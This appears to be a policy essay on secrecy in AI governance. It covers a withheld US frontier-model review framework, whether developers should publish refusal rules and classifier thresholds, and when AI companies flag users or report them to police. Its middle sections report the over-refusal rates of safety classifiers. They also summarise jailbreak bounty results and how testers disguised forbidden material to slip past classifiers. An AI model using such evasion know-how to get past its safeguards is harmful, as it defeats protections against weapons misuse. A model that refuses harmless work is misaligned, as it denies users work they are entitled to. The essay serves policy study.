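On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of the most powerful AI models, mainly to assess how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early. The administration finished the review framework by 1 August. Semafor reported that the administration had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to publish the details.

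Under the order, the tests and the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" are classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI by risk are public. But according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order doesn't make the framework classified. The framework is supposed to contain the terms of access, including those on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protection.

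There is a good case for hiding the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and so avoid a review, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack most worry American officials. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. Hiding it could make it harder to design a model that scores just below it, as Nvidia designed chips to fit the export limits, but the order allows officials to share the threshold "as appropriate" with developers, who are the people best placed to do this.

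Critics concentrated on the terms of access, which are closer to a public rule. In September, 28 groups from the left and right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that Congress needed the text to write its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies would strengthen those companies' position. In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, drew a comparison with banking, saying that outside auditors can hold a bank to its rules only if they know what counts as a violation.

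The largest companies had also helped shape the rules. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference. The White House agreed. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). They may not lose much at first, since the review reportedly covers only the most advanced proprietary models. But a company whose models are approaching that level can't prepare for terms it hasn't seen.

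Unequal treatment is a more serious worry. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued to obtain the framework on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argued that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before and that nobody should take its good faith on trust. The framework is voluntary, so the constitutional fair-notice rule probably doesn't apply, but a company that suspects favouritism still has no public standard to cite.

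Semafor's columnist defended the decision. He acknowledged that governments don't approve drugs or test cars by secret methods, but thought there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. He thought the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private. That is a good reason to keep the results of a review secret, but a weaker one to withhold the terms of the reviews. If the framework contains little, publishing it should do little harm. Another possible defence, based on Woods's argument, is that companies may accept conditions in private that they would resist in public. But outsiders who can't read the terms can't tell what the companies received in return.

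The government has since explained its legal grounds for withholding the text. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged communications such as internal deliberations. Another 28 records identify trusted partners, whose names the government says came from companies' confidential customer lists.

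The government didn't list Exemption 7(E) among its grounds, so it hasn't claimed that publication would help anyone evade the law. Its use of Exemption 5 may be open to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies can't use the privilege for internal deliberations to hide policies they have adopted. But presidential communications have separate protection, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these grounds as of early November.

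The White House has been more open about a different agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises its terms, which include internal controls and an independent external check. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies will have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord covers how companies supervise their own models, so it doesn't reveal the terms on which the government reviews them.

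## Do published refusal rules make AI models easier to misuse?

AI developers restrict what their own models will do, and they too have to decide how much of those restrictions to publish.

An AI developer can publish what it wants a model to refuse, but it doesn't know exactly what the model will refuse. It therefore has no exact limit to publish or hide, unlike a highway authority that starts fining drivers at 57 km/h.

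### From a written rule to a blocked answer

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both restrict their models in several layers:

- a written policy sets out what the model should and shouldn't do;
- training teaches the model to follow the policy;
- classifiers, which run alongside the model, score conversations and block the ones that look harmful;
- staff and automated systems review accounts afterwards.

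Suppose someone asks for help making a nerve agent. The policy forbids it, so a trained model will probably refuse. If the user finds a wording that the model answers, a classifier may stop the answer partway through. If the classifier misses it, a later review may find the conversation.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains why the models don't fully follow it. OpenAI writes the Spec up to three months ahead of the models, so their training may not have caught up. Training can also teach behaviour that nobody intended, and it can't cover every situation that users create. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

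Classifiers have a similar gap between the written rule and the enforced one. Anthropic trains some of its classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each kind of content. The researchers vary the examples by translating and rewording them, then train the classifiers on them to estimate how likely a new conversation is to be harmful. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the researchers choose.

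Researchers set the threshold partly by counting false alarms. For one version, they tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most attacks without blocking too many conversations from two public test sets. The constitution doesn't determine how many false alarms are too many.

The enforced boundary can therefore change a lot while the list of forbidden content stays the same. Sharma and colleagues' first classifiers, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version covering the same subject refused about 1.7%. For that version, the researchers had listed more kinds of permitted content and reset the thresholds, among other changes. Someone who knew only the forbidden list couldn't have told which version was in use.

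Software errors can also change where a restriction takes effect. In one of Anthropic's tests, the rule was clear and the classifier correctly flagged an answer as harmful, but an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the flag.

### What developers publish and withhold

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, contains hard rules, which users can't override, and defaults, which they can. A user who wants the model to make fun of him can override the default against abuse just by asking, so publishing that default doesn't make the model easier to misuse. Misuse is a concern mainly with the hard rules, most of which forbid help with things like catastrophic harm, physical injury and crime.

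OpenAI illustrates its rules with short examples of good and bad answers, often to a request "near an important decision boundary". In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. This marks a line quite precisely, but an adversary gains nothing from it, because the model will help anyone who asks. An example would be more useful to an adversary if it showed how much the model will explain about a dangerous subject before it stops.

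OpenAI gives several reasons for publishing. Users can tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and they can argue with the choice. OpenAI's staff get a shared vocabulary, and people testing the models get a list of the main things to test. OpenAI also released a set of test scenarios with the essay, so outsiders can see how it checks the models against the document.

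OpenAI says the Model Spec leaves out some of its training methods and doesn't include "every internal policy distinction". It says the goal is to make the most important decisions understandable. That leaves open whether OpenAI also withholds some distinctions because they would help people evade the rules.

Anthropic has published more detail about one dangerous subject, cybersecurity. In a 2026 post on the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5, it sorted requests into four categories. "Dual use" work is work that both attackers and defenders do, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a weakness in other software.

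| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | hacking a system to test its security, developing exploits | block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can find | allow many requests but block a large fraction |
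| Benign use | fixing known weaknesses, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | allow |

Anthropic blocks part of the low-risk category on purpose and calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers refuse some harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It illustrated the margin with a diagram but gave no number for its size.

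A wide margin makes it safer to publish the categories, but it protects less well against someone who disguises a dangerous request as a harmless one.

One of the boundaries in the post depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software weaknesses that other widely available models can't find, but is willing to let it find the rest. A request in the high-risk category may therefore become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, even if Anthropic changes nothing.

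Anthropic uses the same reasoning in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, Anthropic would rate that as far more serious than the same discovery today, which would score zero because every scanner now detects the flaw. Someone who knows the exact wording of the rule therefore still has to find out what other tools can do.

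The scale also rates a jailbreak as more severe if the technique is public or easy to find. Anthropic thus treats publishing an attack as a danger in itself, even though it publishes the categories the attacker is trying to get around. The two policies are compatible because a list of categories, unlike a working attack, doesn't get anyone past the classifier. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer way to publish flaws, in which each AI system has a public record that gives every safety flaw that has been fixed its own identifier, much as security flaws in ordinary software have.

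Developers are more secretive about how their classifiers work. Sharma and colleagues outline their method but omit some details "to preserve system security". When Anthropic reported on its safeguards in May 2025, it removed information that could help threat actors.

But Anthropic has also published some exact settings. Its newest system for blocking weapons information combines two scores, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores' weights as 0.55 and 0.45. An attacker can't do much with these numbers without the trained classifiers that produce the scores, just as knowing how a cipher works doesn't help much without the key.

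It is harder to say what other companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, including which model behaviours they permit or prohibit and how they enforce their rules for users. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, although many of the questions had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the middle group.

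A high score doesn't mean that a company has made a good decision about its refusal rules, because the index adds a point for each disclosure and subtracts none for disclosures that help attackers. Wan and colleagues consider it an open question when transparency really conflicts with other values.

### What the testers knew

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, and these tests are the best available evidence on how well the restrictions hold. Knowing what Anthropic told the testers helps in interpreting the results.

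Sharma and colleagues ran the first large test. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions about weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all such questions. They estimated from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,700 hours, though the total could be from 3,200 to 7,400.

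Nobody found a universal jailbreak. No submitted method got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unprotected model, the best submission got answers to five questions. The most successful tester got answers to six across all of their submissions.

The testers had the ten questions from the start, and the researchers described the system's design to them. For most of the program, the researchers also told testers which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. In describing the task, the researchers don't mention giving testers the constitution.

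In February 2025, Anthropic held a public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least one question, spending about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

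By the time of the public test, anyone could read Sharma and colleagues' paper, which refers readers to an appendix for the full constitution on chemical weapons. Publishing the constitution may have helped the winners, but other changes may have helped them too. There were more participants, and they got quicker feedback and had fewer questions to answer on a narrower subject. They were probably also attacking less strict classifiers than the ones that had refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

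Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems. They counted a serious failure whenever an attack got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
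| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The fourth system has the lowest failure rate, but one failure is too few to rank it with confidence. If it failed as often as the third, there would be about a 48% chance of seeing no more than one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. Even if it failed as often as the oldest system, the chance would be about 12%.

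No tester in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the third or fourth system. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the program found some for the third, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a paid program can miss universal jailbreaks that exist.

For the third and fourth systems, Cunningham and colleagues also gave testers sample questions and the grading criteria, which they concluded made testers significantly more efficient. This is the closest these tests come to showing that information helps people get past an AI restriction. However, the criteria described what would count as a useful harmful answer and didn't show what the classifier would block. The researchers also replaced half of the questions, changed the rewards and made access to the model easier, so they can't isolate the effect of the information.

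The failure rates also don't show whether published rules make misuse easier. Testers with the criteria found serious failures in the third system about as often as earlier testers had in the second. They took less time on average to find each failure, but this could be because they were attacking a different system.

In all of these programs, the testers knew which questions they had to get answered, and those questions were clearly forbidden. Anyone can guess without reading a policy that a model should refuse to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Successful testers generally disguised forbidden material so that the classifiers missed it, or got the grader to accept answers of little practical use. Neither method requires knowing exactly where the written rule ends.

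The tests therefore measure how well a system withstands people who know what it is supposed to block. They don't compare a published rule with a hidden one, because no group of testers attacked the same system under the same conditions without that knowledge.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an automated test of their improved classifiers, in which 86% of 10,000 artificial attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers therefore stop many attacks written in advance, but the test provides little evidence about the effect of disclosure, because the researchers didn't vary what an attacker knew about the rule.

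### What a refusal gives away

Hiding a refusal rule keeps it from people who only read policies. But anyone with an account can learn about it from what the model answers and refuses. If attempts take little time or money and users can see the results, the earlier calculation about probing suggests that the rule won't stay secret for long.

That arithmetic applied to a single number, but requests don't fall on a single scale from harmless to harmful. A classifier can give different scores to two requests that mean the same thing. A prober can find wordings that work, but neither ten well-chosen trials nor the published policy would show him the whole boundary.

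An attacker who gets a refusal learns that his wording failed, which is what he most wants to know. The refusal is much less informative to an honest user, who wants to know whether her request is really forbidden or only fell into the safety margin.

Suppose half of the requests near a boundary are forbidden, and the system blocks 95% of these and 40% of the permitted ones. The probability that a blocked request was forbidden is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. If the system blocked only 2% of the permitted requests, the probability would be about 98%. The more permitted requests the system blocks, the less an honest user learns from a refusal, and the more she needs the written rule.

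An attacker also can't easily tell whether the model's answers work. In Anthropic's public test, participants learned from the grader at once whether they had obtained something harmful, but someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, which is slow and difficult.

An attacker would also have good reason to doubt the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74% of them correctly when asked normally. Its score dropped to 49% with one technique for evading the classifiers and to 32% with another. The attacker therefore had to give up some accuracy to evade the restriction, much as chipmakers had to give up performance to satisfy the second set of export limits. But the size of the loss depended on the technique, and the researchers warn that attackers could probably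 find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

This suggests that feedback on answer quality may help attackers more than the text of the rule does. A developer can also change its classifiers when it discovers an attack. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the public test so that participants could look for weaknesses in one version, but it says it could respond quickly in normal use.

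Secrecy works particularly badly when adversaries share what they learn and honest outsiders aren't allowed to test the system. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) describe this situation in *Position*, a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Offenders work together to get around safeguards, while developers typically disclose only general descriptions of how the safeguards work. American law prohibits deliberately generating such images, so most researchers can't test whether the safeguards fail and have to rely on what developers tell them. Offenders ignore the law and learn by trying to get around the safeguards.

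Kale and colleagues say these conditions make it hard to achieve the strong guarantees needed for child safety. They don't measure whether fuller descriptions would help offenders.

### People who work near the line

The average user will rarely notice these classifiers. In a summary of the newest system for blocking weapons information, Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000, during a month of ordinary traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for the original classifiers. The improvement looks smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, where their version of the older design refused 0.073%. The second and third systems in the table refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the newest one.

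An average can also hide a high rate of mistaken refusals for a small group of users. Suppose that a million requests include 5,000 about chemistry, and that 400 of the 500 mistaken refusals are among them. Chemists would then have 8% of their requests mistakenly refused, compared with about 0.01% for everyone else. Sharma and colleagues found that mistaken refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

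The burden on legitimate cybersecurity work is deliberate. Fable 5's high-risk category includes tasks that security professionals do every day, such as breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic says this work differs from a crime in who does it and with what authorisation, which a classifier can't reliably determine from the conversation alone.

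Publishing the categories helps such a professional even when the model refuses her requests. She learns that her work is in a blocked category, so she can stop rewording her requests and use another tool or ask Anthropic for special access. An attacker who reads the same list learns that the model should refuse him, which he would probably have learned from one attempt anyway.

The strongest argument for secrecy here is that a detailed list of what the model will do near a forbidden subject could help someone plan a series of allowed requests that add up to something harmful, as people split deposits to stay below $10,000. Anthropic's list is general enough that it probably saves an attacker little time, but a list of exact cases with their classifier scores might save a lot.

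Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, varies restrictions by user, giving approved security professionals access to models with fewer blocks. Its three levels are Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can apply only for Defense. Anthropic and the US government together review new organisations in depth for the Specialized level.

Anthropic publishes the general considerations behind its decisions, such as what an organisation does, who its work ultimately serves and whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, but not exactly how it weighs them. Publishing these criteria is less risky than publishing classifier scores, because an attacker can reword a request in seconds but can't easily invent a credible security company. In the terms that Cofone and Strandburg borrow from economics, a verified identity is closer to an index, which people can't change,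 than to a signal, which they can.

Attackers could still steal an approved user's account, so Anthropic requires approved users to protect their logins. Those with Defense access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a login method that resists phishing.

Verification burdens honest users too. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, keeps data by default to monitor for misuse, and may later narrow or withdraw access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

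The program's page also shows that even honest users who read the rules carefully can't be sure what the system will do. Anthropic's Fable 5 list classes taking malware apart as benign, so the classifiers aren't supposed to block it. But according to the program's page, "malware analysis" on the generally available models "may be interrupted". Both can be true, because Anthropic expects its safety margin to catch some benign work, and the page also covers newer models. Still, an analyst who had read only the list wouldn't expect her work to be blocked.

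### An experiment that could answer the question

To find out whether publishing a rule makes a model easier to misuse, a developer would have to give the same model to matched groups of testers and vary only what it tells them about the rule.

The first difficulty is that the most important rules are already public, so testers in the "hidden" group might have read the Model Spec or Anthropic's categories. The developer could avoid this by inventing a forbidden subject, such as the formula for an imaginary substance, and training a model and its classifiers to protect it. A tester who succeeded would also learn nothing dangerous.

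The developer would sort testers by experience and then assign them at random to three groups:

- one group gets a sentence naming the forbidden subject;
- one gets the full written policy, with examples near the boundary;
- one gets the policy and also sees the classifier's score after every attempt.

Everyone would have the same model, classifiers, questions, pay and time. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the policy text helps an attacker. Comparing the last two would show how much the scores help, which matters to a developer willing to publish its policy but not its thresholds.

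The experiment should record how long each tester takes to succeed. If the group with the policy is ahead on the first day but not after a week, publication mainly saves attackers some probing. If it stays ahead, the policy has given them information that probing doesn't provide. The experiment would have to run for more than a few days, since nobody passed all eight questions in Anthropic's public test until the sixth day.

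An experiment comparing testers with and without the published policy should also record how often each tester triggers a block, because knowing the rule might help people avoid detection even if it doesn't help them succeed. Suppose each tester without the policy triggers 40 blocks before succeeding, and each tester with it triggers 10. If each block has a 2% chance of leading to an account review, the chance of at least one review is about 55% for a tester without the policy and 18% for a tester with it.

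The experiment would need to measure a more common outcome than complete success. In Anthropic's public test, four of the 339 participants who passed at least one question passed all eight, or about 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a developer would need about 2,000 testers in each group. If it chose a milestone that 20% of testers reach without the policy, it could detect an increase to 35% with about 140 in each group, which would be feasible for a company that has already recruited hundreds.

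A parallel experiment could measure how much publication helps honest users. Security professionals would do ordinary defensive tasks with the model, and half of them would have the written policy. The developer could then compare how many tasks each group finished, how many requests the classifiers blocked, and how many people gave up on work that the policy allowed. Without these figures, a developer who found that publication helps attackers a little would not know whether it helps defenders more.

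Developers could start without waiting for a specially built model. For example, Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers sample questions and grading criteria. They could have given this information to only a randomly chosen half of the testers and measured how much it helped.

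## Should the thresholds for monitoring AI users be public?

A monitoring threshold determines whether an AI company responds to a user's request by flagging the account, having someone read the conversation, banning the user or calling the police. It is separate from a refusal rule, which determines which requests the model answers.

### Silent flags and late feedback

Someone who asks for forbidden information learns within seconds that the model won't give it, but users usually can't tell whether their conversation has been flagged or whether anyone has reviewed it. The earlier arithmetic on probing showed how quickly a prober finds a limit when he can tell that he has crossed it. Without that signal, a monitoring threshold can stay secret for much longer than a refusal rule.

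Nobody can find a monitoring threshold by trial and error from bans and police visits. A banned user gets some information, but he loses his account and can't tell which of his messages led to the ban. A police visit comes later and has far worse consequences. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and he went on to threaten to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which gave the local sheriff two months of his chats in May. Police arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës*.

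OpenAI had already explained in 2025 that its staff review threats against other people and may contact the police if harm is imminent, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. The man in Florida may not have known about this policy or may not have cared, but he was not planning around it. A monitoring system catches people like him whether or not the policy is public.

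Secrecy also hides mistakes. Users can complain when the model refuses a harmless request, but if a reviewer wrongly dismisses a serious threat, nobody outside the company finds out unless something terrible happens.

### What AI developers disclose

OpenAI's fullest public account of its monitoring is *Our commitment to community safety*, which it posted in April 2026. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which may end in a report to the police.

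| Stage | What OpenAI explains | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated flag | the kinds of tool it uses, such as classifiers and blocklists | the scores or signals that trigger a flag |
| Human review | reviewers consider context and patterns over time | how many flags they dismiss |
| Ban | the forbidden uses, and the right to appeal | how serious or frequent a breach has to be |
| Report to police | there must be an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others | the "structured criteria" for judging risk |

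OpenAI publishes the general rule at each stage but not the exact threshold. It treats suicidal users differently. Under the 2025 policy, the model directed them to helplines, and OpenAI did not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

OpenAI discloses few figures about violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation that it made in the first half of 2026, but not how many threats of violence it reported to police. At the end of October it announced more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, objected that OpenAI gave no baseline. Two hundred referrals out of 250 serious cases would suggest a very different threshold for referral from 200 out of 20,000.

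OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and another every six months, with data and anonymised examples, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation automatically in the most serious cases, and repeated incidents may lead to a temporary suspension. Both measures interrupt a dangerous exchange, but they also reveal to users that they have reached a limit, which a silent flag does not.

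Anthropic discloses less about when it acts. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), it says it investigates patterns of violations and may warn users or close their accounts. It also uses software to summarise many interactions, so that staff can spot misuse that no single conversation would reveal. It gives no numerical thresholds. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic had reported a user to the police, and found no published threshold for either.

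### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. According to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI decided that her messages didn't meet its criterion for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It banned the account but contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

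The decision became public ten days after the attack. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. He said afterwards that ministers had expected details of the company's "escalation thresholds" (quoted in Unpublished, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*).

Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that the company had made its criteria more flexible after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers could now find an imminent risk even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. She also disclosed that the company had found a second account of the shooter's after the shooter was publicly named.

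O'Leary said the work on the criteria took place "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). The date would not help anyone avoid detection, but it matters a great deal for judging the company. If the new criteria took effect before 10 February, OpenAI already had a standard under which it would have reported the account, but had not applied it to old cases.

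Solomon asked for this in March. He said in a statement, quoted in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had confirmed the company was reviewing previously flagged cases under its new standards. According to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), Altman also agreed to:

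- set up a direct contact with the RCMP;
- direct people in distress to local services;
- provide a report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders;
- consider how to bring Canadian experts into the review of high-risk cases.

Solomon wanted OpenAI to show its thresholds to the government and to experts working for it. These requests did not include publishing them.

Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it should have done so. Bruno (2026) favours more outside scrutiny in the opinion article *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, but cautions against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the shooter's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and according to Israel National News they had temporarily removed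 firearms.

The case is therefore weak evidence about publication. But it does show a drawback of secrecy, since outside psychologists could not dispute the June 2025 criteria while they were in use. Experts advising OpenAI helped change the criteria, but privately, and the public found out only because people had died.

### Three thresholds from elsewhere

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to iCloud. Software would compare each photo's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Apple's staff would be able to look at an account's matching photos only after the number of matches passed a threshold. Apple first published only its target, which was less than a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account. After a public outcry, it also disclosed the threshold, which was about 30 images.

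Apple also explained how it had reached that number. In a test on 100 million innocent photos, three had matched by mistake. Apple assumed a much worse error rate, one in a million, and that every user's photo library was larger than the largest real one.

At that error rate, someone with 100,000 innocent photos would have 0.1 false matches on average. If mistakes are independent, a threshold of one image would wrongly expose about 9.5% of such people, a threshold of two about one in 200, and a threshold of five about one in 13 million. Outsiders could check this reasoning because Apple had published its assumptions. Within weeks, researchers had constructed pairs of different images with the same fingerprint, which showed that mistakes need not be independent if somebody causes them deliberately. Apple responded with a second fingerprint test on its own servers and kept the details secret.

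A threshold of 30 also meant that Apple would not see smaller collections, and this was public knowledge. Apple accepted this gap to protect innocent users. It paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it the following year, so nobody knows whether offenders would have used the threshold to avoid detection.

Companies that make DNA to order also use a public threshold. They compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and the threshold is the length of the shortest match their software has to detect. A lower threshold catches more dangerous orders but also flags more harmless ones, because related organisms have many short stretches in common. A 2024 US framework for researchers who buy DNA with federal money set the threshold at 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a reduction to 50 planned for October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered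 officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left it unclear whether the reduction would go ahead.

The match length could never realistically have been kept secret, because many competing companies have to set their software to the same length. Companies are also expected to check who each customer is, and knowing the match length doesn't help anyone pass that check.

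The third case is the early-warning systems that many American police departments use to identify officers who may go on to mistreat the public. Rayid Ghani, a data scientist who has worked with several departments on better systems, says a typical rule requires an officer who uses force more than three times in 90 days to meet a supervisor. Some departments complained to him that officers could easily game such rules. An officer close to the limit could be careful for a few days until an old incident dropped out of the count.

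Ghani points out that the officer's ten careful days are good in themselves, but that over a longer period this behavior defeats the goal of finding officers who need help. He doesn't conclude that departments should hide their rules. He suggests measuring things that people can improve only by doing the right thing. His evidence is what departments told him, and he gives no figures on how many officers behaved this way.

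These cases differ in how easily people can tell how close they are to the threshold. An officer can remember how often he has used force, and a driver can check the speedometer. A ChatGPT user can't see how a classifier scored her messages or how many flags her account has, so she would learn little from a published limit of, say, five flags. A detailed checklist would be riskier to publish than a number, because she could compare her messages with it. That is a reason to publish the principle behind a police referral and keep the checklist private, but a much weaker reason to hide how many flags lead to a review.

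### Random review below a published threshold

A developer that publishes a monitoring threshold can still make it risky for users to stay just below it. Suppose it announces that 50 flagged events in a month always lead to a human review, and that below that number each event has a 2% chance of being randomly selected for review. A user with 40 events, like the testers with 40 blocks in the earlier example, then has about a 55% chance of at least one review.

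The rule leaves a user with a single flagged event alone 98% of the time. Publishing these odds doesn't weaken the rule, just as publishing the odds of a random inspection doesn't weaken the inspection.

But there are far more users of that second kind. Suppose a million harmless users have one flagged event each in a month, perhaps because they are writing crime novels, and 100 dangerous users have 40 each. On average, a review would reach these numbers of people:

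| Chance of review per event | Harmless users | Dangerous users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 18 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 55 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 87 |

At a 2% review rate, staff would read the private conversations of more than 360 harmless people for every dangerous person. If staff wrongly reported one in 100 of the harmless people to the police, officers would go to the homes of 200 innocent people, or 20 if the error rate were one in 1,000. The developer could reduce the intrusion by limiting random review to the gravest subjects, or by making review more likely for more serious events.

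Random review also helps only if reviewers recognise danger. OpenAI's staff did read the Tumbler Ridge account, but the failure came at a later stage, where reading more accounts would have made no difference.

### False accusations and people who avoid help

Lowering a threshold catches more real threats but also produces more mistakes. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expected OpenAI's stricter policy to flag more people wrongly. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalled that automatic reporting of child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their own children in the bath. Publishing the threshold doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it lets an innocent person argue that she didn't cross it, which is hard to do if she knows only that she broke a policy on violence.

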